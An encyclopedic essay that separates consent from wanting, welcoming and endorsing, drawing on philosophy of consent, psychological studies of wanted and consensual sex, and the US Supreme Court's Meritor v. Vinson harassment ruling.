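# Consenting versus wanting, welcoming and endorsing

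## Four attitudes and the permission that only one of them gives

Consent is a person's agreement to something that another party does to them or with what belongs to them. It matters because it changes what that party may do. A dentist who drilled into the tooth of a stranger on a bus would commit assault, but she may drill the tooth of a patient who has agreed to it. People can also want what another party does, be glad of it, or approve of it on reflection. These attitudes often accompany consent, so it is easy to take one as proof of another.

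In December 2008 a reader wrote to AskPhilosophers, a website where academic philosophers answer questions from the public. The reader asked whether knowing beyond any reasonable doubt that someone wants what we are about to do is as good as having their consent. The reader was thinking mainly of people who cannot answer, such as the unconscious, since people who want something will usually ask for it or accept it.

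The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2008) replied that in most cases it is wrong to act on a person's desire without her consent. In her example, Bob knows that Alice wants to have sex with him. But he is married and Alice disapproves of her own desire, so she might well not consent. Bob would clearly do wrong if he pursued her because of what he knows, since he knows only that she wants sex, not that she consents to it. Haslanger argued that respecting a person takes more than respecting her desires, especially when she is critical of them herself.

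The reader had asked whether a person who cannot express themselves desires the act. Haslanger thought we should ask instead whether the person would consent to it if able to speak, and that the act is permissible if the answer is yes beyond a reasonable doubt. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and doctors face the same question when a patient is unconscious. A person can desire something they would not consent to. For example, a man who has given up cigarettes and then loses his speech to a stroke may badly crave one but would still refuse it if he could.

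Haslanger also warned that consent may not settle whether two people should have sex. Suppose that Bob wants sex and Alice does not, but she consents because she worries that he will otherwise break up with her. On Haslanger's view, Bob may permissibly initiate sex, but arguably they should not have it. Alice's reluctance does not remove his permission, but it gives him a reason not to act on it. This assumes that Bob made no threat. If he had told Alice that he would leave her unless she agreed, many people would doubt that she had given him permission at all.

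### What the four words mean

To consent is to agree to another party's act in a way that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) gives the example of a traveller desperate to catch a flight who asks to borrow your car. If you say yes, you release him from his obligation to you not to take it. He then has permission, which means he may take the car without wronging you. A permission's scope is the particular acts, persons and times it covers, so agreeing to let him drive to the airport does not permit him to take the car to the mountains for a week. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, follow the usual convention of calling consent "valid" when it gives a genuine moral permission. An agreement made under enough duress or with too little understanding does not give that permission.

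To want something is to desire it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire links it to action, but people don't always act on their desires. In the encyclopedia's example, Janet craves a yellow mango but has none and is unwilling to go shopping. People can want something for its own sake, as Janet wants the mango, or only as a means to something else, as a patient with toothache wants her tooth drilled so that it stops hurting. If asked whether she wants the drilling, the patient can truthfully say either yes or no. Many arguments about whether somebody "really wanted" something arise from this ambiguity.

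Welcoming another person's approach or act means being glad of it and receiving it as invited. A woman may welcome an old friend at her door but merely let in the man who has come to read the meter. The law professor Kimberly Ferzan, in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape* (2016), draws a similar line between consent and a request. Allowing a neighbour to walk across your lawn is consent, while inviting him to your house is a request, which communicates a desire that he come. People often use "welcome" more loosely. In Kent Hurtig's *Consent and Normativity*, a host gives permission for a visit by writing that the guest is "more than welcome", and IAI's *The limits of consent* describes consent as turning what would have been a violation into something welcome. That description fits the IAI piece's example of a customer getting a tattoo, but not a dentist's patient who consents to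 treatment without welcoming it. Being glad of an approach also doesn't settle whether a person consents to what comes next, since someone can be delighted to be asked to dance and still say no.

Endorsing is approving on reflection, either of one's own desire or of something already done. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of approving or disapproving of one's own desires in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College define its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire move one to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between the last two with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order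 volition, because he does not want the craving to move him to act.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict also wants the drug and wants not to act on that desire, but he fails, and Frankfurt allows him to say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. The smoker in the Pomona College notes wishes she did not want to smoke. Her opposite would be a woman who loves her craving for a cold swim at dawn and hopes never to lose it. Alice's position is similar to the unwilling addict's, except that she can resist her desire. Haslanger describes her as disapproving of her desire for Bob. If she also wants that desire not to move her, then Bob would be acting on a desire that she herself is trying not to act on.

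An endorsed desire gives no more permission than a disowned one. The swimmer wholeheartedly approves of her craving, but her flatmate still may not drag her out of bed at six. Approval of something already done also comes too late to give permission. If a man's sister cuts up his credit card without asking and he agrees a year later that she was right, she did not have his permission when she did it.

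### Wanted or not, agreed to or not

Wanting and consenting can combine in four ways.

| | She has consented | She has not consented |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants it** | She asks her neighbour to come in and water the plants while she is away, and is relieved that he will. | She would gladly lend her bicycle. Her neighbour knows this and takes it without asking. |
| **She does not want it** | She dreads the filling and tells the dentist to go ahead. | A guest reads her diary while she is cooking. |

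The other party has permission in every row of the left-hand column and in none of the right-hand column. Few people would dispute three of these cells. The bicycle case is harder because the neighbour seems to have done so little wrong, and the owner may laugh when she finds out.

She has still lost something. Renzo, drawing on the philosopher David Owens, argues that people have an interest in controlling whether others wrong them, which is separate from their interest in what others do. You might lend a friend your car to foster the friendship, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether he ever drives it. The bicycle's owner had the same chance to be generous, and the neighbour took that chance away. There is also a practical problem, because her gladness is general and he can't tell from it whether she needs the bicycle on Thursday.

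An example in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, seems to point the other way. A patient agrees to an operation on the septum of his nose. He has had trouble with his tonsils and wants them out too, but forgets to mention it. The surgeon removes them as well. Under the Restatement, the surgeon is not liable, because the patient was actually willing to have the second operation and that willingness constitutes consent. Ferzan relies on this example and on one about a man who tells one neighbour that all his neighbours may use his swimming pool. Another neighbour, who hasn't heard this, goes for a swim and may have had consent.

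In the tonsils case, the drafters count the patient's willingness, not his desire, as the consent. His desire is good evidence of willingness only because nothing suggests that he had any reservation, whereas Alice has both the desire and a reservation. The pool owner had gone further than the patient, since he had made up his mind and told someone, while the owner of the bicycle had decided nothing. The Restatement's own notes report no decided cases of unexpressed consent, and Ferzan mentions a later survey that also found none.

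### Two bad inferences

The table shows that two common inferences are invalid. The first is that if she wants it, he may do it. Alice and the bicycle are counterexamples. The second is that if she doesn't want it, he may not do it. The dreaded filling is a counterexample, and so is most surgery, which, as The Philosophical Salon's *Consent is not a Contract* observes, most people do not want.

The patient does want the filling as a means, but the second inference still fails because some people consent to an act without wanting it even in that sense. The law professor Peter Westen, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* (2004), lists three ways in which a person can choose an act. She may desire it unconditionally, prefer it in the circumstances, or be so indifferent that she is willing to leave it to others. A householder who sees a neighbour crossing the lawn and does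 not care either way lets him cross without wanting him to, for any purpose. Renzo's car owner wants to give permission but need not want the car to go anywhere. The inference would hold if "want" meant whatever a person agrees to, but it would then be useless to anyone who hoped to learn about permission by looking at wants.

A more serious challenge comes from feminist legal theory. In *The Move to Affirmative Consent*, Janet Halley describes the position of Catharine MacKinnon and those who accept her arguments. They hold that women under male domination may consent to sex, but that this consent is worthless, so the law should replace consent with wanting as its test and penalise men who have sexual contact with women who did not want it. They dispute whether consent given under inequality should have its usual force, but they assume that women do consent to sex they do not want. Their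 argument therefore doesn't support a general inference from not wanting to not consenting, though it may be a reason to write a different rule for sex. Ferzan opposes any such rule. She thinks the criminal law should stay out whether a person is enthusiastic or merely accommodating a partner, even if enthusiasm is better.

### What a person does when consenting

Theorists disagree about what it takes to consent. On the mental view, consent is a state of mind, and telling the other party about it only informs him of a permission he already has. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, takes this state to be the waiving of one's objection, while Ferzan takes it to be a decision that "this is okay with me". On the behavioural view, which Dougherty (2019) defends in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, a person gives no permission until she expresses agreement in her behaviour,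 and when the stakes are high she must communicate it. Hurtig illustrates the difference with a letter that a host writes on Monday and a guest reads on Wednesday, and finds it obvious that the host consented on Monday. Both sides can distinguish consent from desire. On the behavioural side, Victor Tadros, whom Renzo quotes, holds that a person can secretly desire an act but cannot secretly consent to it. A mental theorist can say that people decide to waive an objection or accept an act, but do not decide to have a craving.

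Not every mental theorist takes that route. Westen says, in a passage Hurd quotes in her review of his book *The Logic of Consent*, that an unconditional desire is enough for consent in the factual sense, before one asks about freedom and information. Dougherty discusses a case from Alexander, Hurd and Westen that is a severe test of the first inference. Sue wants Sam to have sex with her, but she fears he will think less of her if she shows it, so she resists him with some force. He carries on, and she is delighted. The three theorists say that Sam may be culpable if he saw a significant risk that she was not consenting, but that he did not wrong Sue.

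Many readers will reject that verdict. Dougherty notes that intuitions about such cases conflict and that Sue's active resistance may incline some people to want Sam punished. Even readers who accept the verdict should hesitate to apply it to Alice, because Sue wants Sam to go ahead and is reluctant only to be seen agreeing, whereas Alice has a reservation about the act itself. Westen has to rely on the word "unconditional" to distinguish the two cases. The man may be unable to tell which kind of reservation a woman has, so he has good reason to stop when she refuses, whatever he believes about her desires.

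### When she wants it, approves and says yes

Alice disapproves of her own desire, but another person might want an act, endorse the desire and consent. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), doubts that this removes every objection. In his example, you admire an ornament at a friend's house and she offers it to you. She always wants others to have what they want, and on reflection she approves of being like that, but she became that way because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment. Pettigrew thinks it is still wrong to take the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than if she had never offered it.

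Pettigrew does not attribute this to social pressure alone. He contrasts the friend with Holt, who has a child only to escape the penalties that an unjust society and a partner impose on the childless. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work of a parent, and Holt comes to value it. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective. The friend's upbringing left her little room to work out for herself what to want, whereas Holt had long experience of being a parent and could make up their own mind.

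Rees and Ichikawa discuss a similarly uncomfortable case but explain the discomfort differently. Taylor, a 20-year-old student, becomes infatuated with her professor, who notices and encourages it. She is flattered and excited, she kisses him first, and they have an affair. Rees and Ichikawa think he seriously wrongs her even though she consents. They object to the common explanation that a student cannot consent, because it asks Taylor to see herself as less than a full agent in order to complain about how he treated her. Pettigrew finds a weakness in the friend's consent, but Rees and Ichikawa think Taylor's consent is intact and the wrong lies in the professor's conduct. Renzo's view allows for this kind of wrong. He says that consent waives one right and the obligation that goes with it, so the professor can still wrong Taylor in other ways without violating the right she waived.

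## Studies that measure sexual wanting and consenting separately

Alice, Sue and Taylor are fictional. To find out how many real people are ever in their position, psychologists have asked about desire and agreement in separate questions. Most respondents have been college students, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the population.

### Wanting sex without agreeing to it

Zoë Peterson and Charlene Muehlenhard (2007) objected to the common practice of dividing sex into wanted, consensual sex and unwanted, nonconsensual sex, because it treats wanting and consenting as the same thing and treats wanting as all or nothing. In their study, 77 college women described an experience of rape and 87 described consensual intercourse.

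*Feelings of Wantedness and Consent During Nonconsensual Sex* (Artime and Peterson, 2015) explains how the earlier study defined its terms. A woman wanted sex if she desired it, felt inclined toward it or regarded some aspect of it as good. She consented if she was willing or agreed. The questionnaire also separated wanting the act from wanting its consequences. A woman might want the pleasure of sex but dread a pregnancy, or she might feel no desire but want to keep the relationship. For an overall rating, the researchers asked each woman to think back to the moment just before sex and consider the act itself, the possible consequences of having sex and the possible consequences of not having it. She then rated the sex from −3 (strongly unwanted) to 3 (strongly wanted).

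The women who described a rape gave ratings across this whole scale. Hills, Pleva and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How University Students Use Perceptions of Consent, Wantedness, and Pleasure*, report that 18.9% of them had wanted the act to some degree but had not wanted the consequences. Artime and Peterson report that 74 women gave ratings, so 18.9% is probably 14 women.

None of this sex was consensual. The women had refused or were too intoxicated to agree, and the perpetrators used force, threats or intoxication. Artime and Peterson stress that the women did not want to be raped. The women had some desire to have sex but did not agree to it. Like Alice, people may turn down sex they want for reasons such as not having a condom, intending to wait until marriage or being married to someone else.

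Peterson and Muehlenhard also asked these women how true it was that "I felt that I consented or agreed to this experience", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). 54% chose 1, and 46% chose a higher number. Even if consent is a state of mind, the higher ratings are poor evidence that some of these women consented. A woman who chooses 2 or 3 reports a trace of willingness, but theorists who see consent as a state of mind, such as Ferzan, require a decision to accept the act. Artime and Peterson point out that a woman may be willing at first and then change her mind. They count the act as rape if she outwardly refused or was unable to agree, whatever she felt, and they study the inner feeling because it may affect how she copes afterwards.

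### Why some victims did not call it rape

Some of the women in the rape group did not call their experience rape, and researchers refer to such women as unacknowledged victims. Peterson and Muehlenhard found that unacknowledged victims reported wanting the intercourse more than acknowledged victims did. Women who gave higher ratings of felt consent were also less likely to call the experience rape.

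The most likely explanation is that these women took wanting sex to mean consenting to it. If a woman believes that rape is by definition unwanted, and she remembers wanting sex that evening, she will conclude that it was not rape. However, the women rated their desire some time after the event, and those who had come to think of it as bad sex or a misunderstanding may have remembered more desire than they had felt. Victims are also less likely to call an assault rape when the attacker used little force and they put up little resistance, according to research by Wilson and Miller cited by Hills and colleagues.

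Rees and Ichikawa offer a way to answer the worry that it is disrespectful for a researcher to classify as rape something that the woman herself does not. They argue that people are in a better position than outsiders to judge whether they consented, and that we should usually believe someone who judges that she has suffered a sexual violation. But they think a person's judgment that she has not suffered one deserves less deference, since victims may have strong motives to play down what happened or may not recognize it as a violation until years later. Peterson and Muehlenhard relied on the women's own reports that they had refused or had been too intoxicated to agree, and disagreed with some of the women only about whether to call it rape.

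Artime and Peterson later used the same two ratings to study how victims think after a rape. They emailed all the undergraduates at a Midwestern university, and 838 of the roughly 5,300 women took part. Of these, 314 reported a rape since the age of 14, and 189 answered enough questions for the analysis. Artime and Peterson expected a woman to blame herself more if she had wanted sex, and also if she had felt some consent. Only the prediction about consent held. Women who reported more felt consent were more likely to blame both their behaviour ("I should have fought harder") and their character ("I am passive"). Women who remembered more wanting were less likely to blame their character and held fewer negative beliefs about themselves and the world.

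The two ratings had opposite associations with self-blame, which is good evidence that they measure different things rather than one attitude. It is weaker evidence about causes, because a woman who already blames herself may come to remember having half agreed, and only about one in six of the women who received the email took part.

### Agreeing to sex without wanting it

In Peterson and Muehlenhard's comparison group, half of the women described consensual sex that they rated as unwanted to some degree. O'Sullivan and Allgeier (1998) had already studied consensual but unwanted sexual activity with a method that relies less on memory. They asked 80 male and 80 female American college students in committed dating relationships to keep a diary of their sexual interactions for two weeks. In that time, 38% of the students consented to sexual activity they did not want. Their most common motives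 were to satisfy a partner's needs, to promote intimacy and to avoid tension in the relationship. Most of these students reported positive outcomes.

O'Sullivan and Allgeier counted sex as unwanted when a person showed willingness while feeling no sexual desire. Peterson and Muehlenhard's overall rating of how much the sex was wanted also covered its consequences. A student who felt no desire but was keen to be close to her boyfriend would count as consenting to unwanted sex in O'Sullivan and Allgeier's diaries, yet she might have rated the same encounter positively on Peterson and Muehlenhard's questionnaire. The example of the patient with toothache raises the same problem.

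Hills and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Vannier and O'Sullivan in which 17% of sexual encounters involved someone who went along without desire. Artime and Peterson cite surveys in which 50% to 55% of women said they had ever consented to unwanted sex. These figures are compatible with each other and with the diary figure because the first is a share of encounters, the second is a share of women over their lifetimes, and the diary figure is a share of people over two weeks.

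O'Sullivan and Allgeier pointed out that earlier surveys on sexual assault had often asked people whether they had experienced "unwanted" sex and had treated a yes as a report of sex without consent, though some of those who said yes had probably agreed. Such surveys could also miss some rapes, since a woman who wanted sex but did not consent to it might answer no. Some researchers still combine wanting and consenting. In *Attitudes Toward Sexual and Digital Consent and Institutional Distrust*, "internal consent" covers feelings of desire as well as agreement, comfort, safety and readiness. On a scale built from that definition, a person who agreed freely but felt no desire would seem to have consented less than a partner who felt desire.

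### How students judge invented encounters

If victims' own desire affects whether they call something rape, a complainant's desire may affect jurors' judgment too. Hills, Seib and colleagues (2020), in *Consent, wantedness, and pleasure*, ran a series of experiments on how students make this judgment. They wrote 24 scenarios of two or three sentences about sex between people who know each other. The scenarios varied whether the main character, always "you", agreed to the sex, wanted it and found it pleasurable, with three scenarios for each of the eight combinations. In one, you are in the mood and you and your partner both agree to have sex, but you dislike how your partner behaves and feel uncomfortable. Hills and colleagues included pleasure because people can become physically aroused even during a rape, and they expected students to take pleasure as a sign that no rape had occurred.

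In the first experiment, 131 psychology undergraduates at two British universities rated each scenario from 1 ("not at all rape") to 8 ("definitely rape"). Consent made the largest difference, with scenarios averaging 5.03 without it and 2.22 with it. Unpleasant scenarios averaged 4.28 and pleasurable ones 2.97, while unwanted scenarios averaged 3.86 and wanted ones 3.39. The students gave a good deal of weight to pleasure and a little to wanting, although the legal definition depends only on consent.

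Because a jury has to say yes or no, the researchers also asked 88 other students to judge whether or not each scenario was rape. The students judged 65% of the non-consensual scenarios and 9.35% of the consensual ones to be rape. Wanting made no significant difference to the verdicts on average, but it did matter in combination with consent and pleasure.

Hills and colleagues conclude that many students fail to recognise rape by an acquaintance. This may well be true, but the 65% is a rough measure of it. The researchers gave students the legal definition of rape only at the end of the experiment. They also left the words "agree" and "consent" out of the non-consensual scenarios, so readers had to notice the lack of consent themselves. A separate group of 18 students sorted every scenario correctly when asked directly about consent. The students who gave verdicts had no such prompt, and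 some may have assumed that the person had said yes.

Hills and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios also differed in ways unrelated to the three variables. Some mentioned a cheating partner, others a missing condom or a desire for power. Each combination had three scenarios, so a single unusual one could shift the average. An effect like this may explain a strange result among the 37 men in the first experiment, who rated non-consensual, unpleasant sex as *more* like rape if the person had wanted it (6.54) than if the person had not (5.66).

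In the follow-up study, Hills and colleagues asked students to explain in writing why they thought each scenario was or was not rape. The students often cited consent, sometimes with a remark about pressure or force, but they disagreed about which scenarios showed it. So at least part of the missing 35% probably comes from disagreement about what happened in the story. Hills and colleagues also cite more worrying work by McHugh, in which real and mock jurors tended to ignore a lack of consent if the victim had wanted sex.

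In the later experiments, whether students imagined themselves as the initiator or the other person made no significant difference. Showing them a video from a British government campaign against abuse in teenage relationships did not help either. Men relied on pleasure and wanting more than women did, and people who scored high on benevolent sexism (a favourable view of women that expects them to keep to traditional roles) relied on them more than low scorers did.

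The students in the first experiment also rated how distressing they would find each scenario, from 1 to 8. These are the averages.

| | You agreed | You did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted and pleasurable** | 1.46 | 4.10 |
| **Wanted but not pleasurable** | 4.84 | 6.21 |
| **Unwanted but pleasurable** | 4.54 | 4.59 |
| **Unwanted and not pleasurable** | 5.55 | 6.12 |

The students expected wanting the sex to lower distress by about 1.9 points if the person agreed, but by only about 0.2 points if the person did not, averaging over pleasure. They also expected agreed but unwanted sex to be nearly as distressing as unwanted sex without agreement. These expectations are much gloomier than the accounts in O'Sullivan and Allgeier's diaries, perhaps because the diarists knew their partners' needs and their own reasons for agreeing, while the students had only two or three sentences to judge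 from.

### What people take "I consent" to convey

Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, studied the subject through ordinary language. They presented expressions of consent in context to a total of 1,232 participants, and studied which expressions sounded acceptable and what people inferred from them. They also analyzed text using natural language processing.

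Judgments about whether a sentence sounds right can reveal what a word suggests. A patient can naturally tell a surgeon "I consent to your operating on me", but it is odd for a surgeon to tell a patient "I consent to operating on you" unless somebody has been pressing her to operate. Garzón and colleagues found that people associate consent with the person an act is done to, and that they take a speaker who consents to want the act as a means to something else. The typical case is a patient who accepts a treatment to get well.

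Listeners who infer this will sometimes be wrong, as they would be about the householder who lets his neighbour cross the lawn. But his case is unusual, and listeners can reasonably assume that someone who agrees to an operation sees some benefit in it.

Garzón and colleagues found that people think wanting something as a means to something else is an adequate standard in other areas of life, but not for sex. The researchers suggest that this explains why so many writers are dissatisfied with sexual consent. If "I consent" conveys "I will accept this for the sake of something else", it conveys less than most people think sex should involve.

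However, people who find a standard inadequate might mean either of two things. They might think that a man has no permission to have sex with a woman who agrees only as a means to something else, or that he has permission but the sex still falls short of what it should be. Haslanger took the second view of Bob and the reluctant Alice, and it seems the more plausible reading of the public's doubts. On the first view, many of the students in the diary study would have been victims of their partners, and so would both members of a tired couple who have sex only because they are trying to conceive.

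### Whether agreed but unwanted sex is wrong

Few writers in this dispute say that agreed but unwanted sex is always rape. The law professor Robin West argues that it can harm the person who agrees without being rape. The psychologist Nicola Gavey, in her 2005 book *Just Sex?*, describes a grey area between rape and sex that both people freely choose. Some of the heterosexual women she had interviewed had given in to pressure short of force or threats. Others went along with partners who applied no direct pressure, because they did not feel entitled to stop or did not know how to refuse. The women thought something had been wrong but did not describe it as rape.

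In *Unjust Sex vs Rape*, Cahill accepts Gavey's grey area and tries to distinguish it from sexual assault. She doubts that the presence of consent is enough to tell the two apart, because some of the men in Gavey's interviews sought it persistently. The women felt that yes was the only answer that would count. If a woman hesitated, her partner would question and try to persuade her, but if she gave in, he would ask for no explanation. Suggesting something else would have sounded like another refusal.

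Cahill says such a man uses the woman's agency against her. He needs her agreement, which only a person capable of deciding can give, but he lets her decide only whether to accept what he has already planned. Her yes then makes the encounter look fairer than it is. A rapist, by contrast, overrides her agency or exploits her inability to exercise it. Cahill declines to rank the two harms and leaves open whether some of the grey area should be illegal.

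In her view, the ethical question is whether any desire the woman has could make a real difference to what happens. If the man would take a different suggestion seriously, she says, the encounter is no longer in the grey area. Her argument therefore does not condemn everyone who agrees to sex for reasons other than desire.

In *Presupposition and Consent*, Ichikawa (2020) gives an example he regards as unproblematic. On a date, Bob asks to kiss Alice. She feels no particular chemistry but says yes because she does not want to reject him and thinks attraction might develop. It does, and she is later glad she agreed. In their settled relationship, she sometimes has sex with him because she loves him and wants to make him feel good. Ichikawa holds that Alice consented each time and that such cases refute the claim that consent must be enthusiastic, if anyone means it literally. Hills and colleagues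 likewise mention couples who have sex to strengthen their relationship or to have a child.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. They can agree about a woman whose partner would happily have gone to sleep if she had said no, and about one whose partner would have sulked until she gave in. The motives that O'Sullivan and Allgeier recorded don't distinguish these cases. "To avoid tension" could describe a small kindness to a disappointed boyfriend or giving in each night to get some rest. Hills and colleagues cite some studies that found agreeing to unwanted sex benefited relationships, and others that found unwanted memories, avoidance and emotional numbing. It would help to have a diary study that recorded how these people's partners responded when they said no.

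It is harder to agree on where the grey area ends. Gavey's examples include women who let sex happen with a rough and brutish man because they felt unable to stop it. Many readers would call some of those cases rape. Cahill replies that the women themselves found their experiences ambiguous, that philosophers have no agreed definition of rape with which to correct them, and that society treats these encounters as a normal part of heterosexual life. The women's own view is weaker evidence if Rees and Ichikawa are right that people often fail to recognise when someone has violated them.

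*A Phenomenological Approach to Sexual Consent* (Anderson, 2022) describes how philosophers differ over consent given such cases: some would reject it as a guide to sexual ethics, some would keep it as one consideration among others, and some would redefine it. Lawmakers have mostly asked for agreement. *The Complexities of Sexual Consent Among College Students* (Muehlenhard, Humphreys and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 2014 California law that requires universities to define consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary agreement". A student who agrees out of affection, without desire, can meet that definition.

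### Whether "consent" implies that someone else asked

Ichikawa's main argument is that describing someone as "consenting" to do something presupposes that another person is trying to get them to do it. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" takes for granted that China used to stockpile them. So do "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" and "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?", because presuppositions usually remain when a speaker negates a sentence or turns it into a question.

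He finds the same pattern with consent. If you run a marathon to test your limits and nobody asked you to, it would be odd to say that you consented to it, which suggests that you ran it for somebody else, and just as odd to say that you did not consent, which suggests that somebody made you. Invitations usually work the same way. If a friend asks whether you would like to come hiking and you gladly accept, you have not "consented" to the hike, though you might have consented if you felt that you could not say no.

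Several feminist writers had made related complaints. MacKinnon observed that nobody describes a wonderful night by saying they consented to it, and Carole Pateman objected that talk of consent always has the man proposing and the woman consenting. Ichikawa found the pattern even in nonsexual examples. In eight of the eleven thought experiments about consent that he counted in Alexander's *The Ontology of Consent*, a man or boy seeks something that would violate a woman's or girl's rights if she did not agree.

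Ichikawa concludes that permissible sex does not require consent, though he does not think that nonconsensual sex can be permissible. When two people decide together to have sex and neither is giving in, he thinks it is wrong to say either that they consented or that they did not, because both descriptions assume that one of them was yielding to the other. A rapist does impose his will on his victim, so it is correct to say that she did not consent.

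Tattoos are an awkward case for Ichikawa. A customer chooses a design and asks for it, yet most people would say that she consents to the tattoo. Ichikawa accepts that this is slightly improper English and attributes it to the influence of legal forms. Alternatively, "consent" could presuppose having the act done to one, whoever suggested it. Garzón and colleagues' results give this view some support, but it is hard to reconcile with the case of Alice, who can certainly consent to doing something *for* Bob at his request. Ichikawa allows that different presuppositions may dominate in different settings.

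*Developing Valid and Feasible Measures of Sexual Consent for Experience Sampling Methodology* provides some evidence for Ichikawa's view. When asked to comment on possible questionnaire items, several participants disliked "consented to" and "agreed to" because the words seemed to give only one person's perspective. They preferred "the sexual activity itself felt consensual", which they took to include both people. This preference partly counts against Ichikawa, who thinks that "consensual" carries the same presupposition as the verb "consent". The researchers kept the preferred item and used it to represent agreement and wanting together.

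Even if Ichikawa is right about the word "consent", people still need each other's permission. A woman who takes her partner's hand and leads him to the bedroom would not be consenting in Ichikawa's sense, because the idea was hers. Her partner can be at least as sure that he may join her as if he had asked and she had said yes. But her invitation doesn't give him permission for whatever he might like to do next.

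## Two supreme courts on unwelcome and unwanted sexual conduct

When a complainant denies having invited sexual conduct, a court has to decide which of the complainant's attitudes toward it matters. The supreme courts of the United States and Canada have used different words for that attitude. In 1986 the US court held that a claim of sexual harassment at work depends on whether the advances were "unwelcome". In 1999 the Canadian court wrote that, for one purpose in the law of sexual assault, consent means that the complainant "wanted" the touching.

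### Mechelle Vinson and the bank

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Meritor Savings Bank, FSB v. Vinson et al* (1986) began when Mechelle Vinson sued her former employer, the bank, and her supervisor there, Sidney Taylor, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII bars employers from discriminating in the terms or conditions of employment because of a person's race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

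The opinion, which Justia publishes in full, sets out both accounts. Taylor managed a branch of the bank and hired Vinson as a trainee teller in 1974. She rose to assistant branch manager, and nobody disputed that she had earned her promotions. In September 1978 she went on indefinite sick leave, and in November the bank dismissed her for taking too much leave.

Vinson testified that Taylor was fatherly towards her during her probation, but then took her to dinner and suggested they go to a motel. She said she refused at first, then agreed because she was afraid of losing her job. She estimated they had intercourse 40 or 50 times over the next several years. She also said he fondled her in front of other staff, followed her into the women's restroom, and raped her several times. She said the sexual conduct ended after 1977, when she began seeing a steady boyfriend. Taylor denied that anything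 sexual had ever happened between them and said she was accusing him because of a work dispute.

The trial judge did not decide which of them was telling the truth, but found that any sexual relationship they had had was voluntary and had nothing to do with Vinson's job, so she was not a victim of harassment. This was odd, because neither of them had described a voluntary affair; she had described fear and force, and he had denied everything.

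Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Supreme Court, thought the judge had probably made at least one of two mistakes. The first was to assume that an employee has no harassment claim unless she loses money or a promotion. The Court held that an abusive working environment is enough if the harassment is severe or pervasive. The second was to treat Vinson's voluntary participation as a reason to reject her claim. Rehnquist wrote that it is no defence that nobody forced the complainant to take part against her will. The "gravamen", or essence, of a harassment claim is that the advances were "unwelcome". He took that word from guidelines issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

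The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding that Taylor had harassed Vinson. Rehnquist remarked that nobody yet knew whether Taylor had made any advances.

### Why an employee might go along

An employee may take part freely after a supervisor's advance and still not be glad that he made it. On Vinson's account, she did not want her supervisor to proposition her, but once he had, she had to choose between going to the motel and risking her job. A judge might call her choice voluntary because nobody physically forced her to go, but it is no evidence that she was glad he asked.

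A dentist's patient also agrees to something she does not welcome, but the dentist didn't cause her toothache, whereas Taylor had power over the job that Vinson was afraid to lose. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote separately about the bank's liability, argued that a supervisor can impose unwelcome sexual conduct on subordinates precisely because they understand him to have the employer's authority.

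If Taylor made Vinson's job depend on sex, many people would deny that her agreement gave him permission. An advantage of asking whether his advances were welcome is that the Court did not need to decide whether her consent was valid. People disagree about how much pressure invalidates consent, but a judge can find that an employee dreaded her supervisor's advances without resolving that disagreement.

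The test also protects an employee whose consent was valid. Suppose a woman who doesn't fear for her job sleeps with her boss once, hoping he will stop pestering her. She may have waived her right not to be touched by him, but she still has a claim to a workplace where she doesn't have to fend him off.

It is less clear whether a boss's flirting is unwelcome if an employee neither welcomes it nor minds it. In ordinary English, an "unwelcome" visitor is one the host would rather not see, and she doesn't feel that way about the flirting. She would probably lose her case either way, since conduct she doesn't mind is unlikely to have made her workplace abusive.

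### Proving that an advance was unwelcome

Rehnquist acknowledged that unwelcomeness is hard to prove and depends largely on whom the court believes. He also described what the complainant has to prove in two ways. In one passage, the question is whether Vinson indicated by her conduct that the advances were unwelcome. In another, it is whether a complainant "found" them unwelcome. An employee who hates the advances but smiles because she needs the job finds them unwelcome, but she may not have indicated this by her conduct.

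A man who honestly thinks that a colleague enjoys his attention deserves some warning, which is a reason to require a signal. But the requirement is hardest on the employees who have most to fear from giving one. Vinson gave one on the first evening, when she refused. She never reported Taylor afterwards, explaining that she was afraid of him. The bank's complaints procedure apparently required employees to go first to their supervisor, who in her case was Taylor. The justices raised this when they discussed the bank's liability, but it also made her silence poor evidence that she had come to welcome his advances.

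Under the EEOC guidelines, a court should look at the whole record, including the nature of the advances and their context. The trial judge had admitted much testimony about Vinson's dress and sexual fantasies. The Court of Appeals thought this testimony "had no place in this litigation", but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Rehnquist wrote that a complainant's sexually provocative speech or dress is "obviously relevant" to whether she found particular advances unwelcome, and he left the trial judge to weigh that relevance against the risk of unfair prejudice. A commentary published with the opinion in one archive lists this ruling among the limits the Court placed on people who sue for harassment.

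The obvious objection to the test is that it makes the complainant's own conduct an issue in the case. A woman who sues over her supervisor's behaviour may have to listen to witnesses describe her clothes, and some women will decide not to sue. Such evidence is also weak. Everyone in the branch saw what Vinson wore, so her clothes could hardly show that she welcomed an advance from one man in particular. Similarly, a person who enjoys risqué conversation with her colleagues may still be appalled when her manager suggests they go to a motel.

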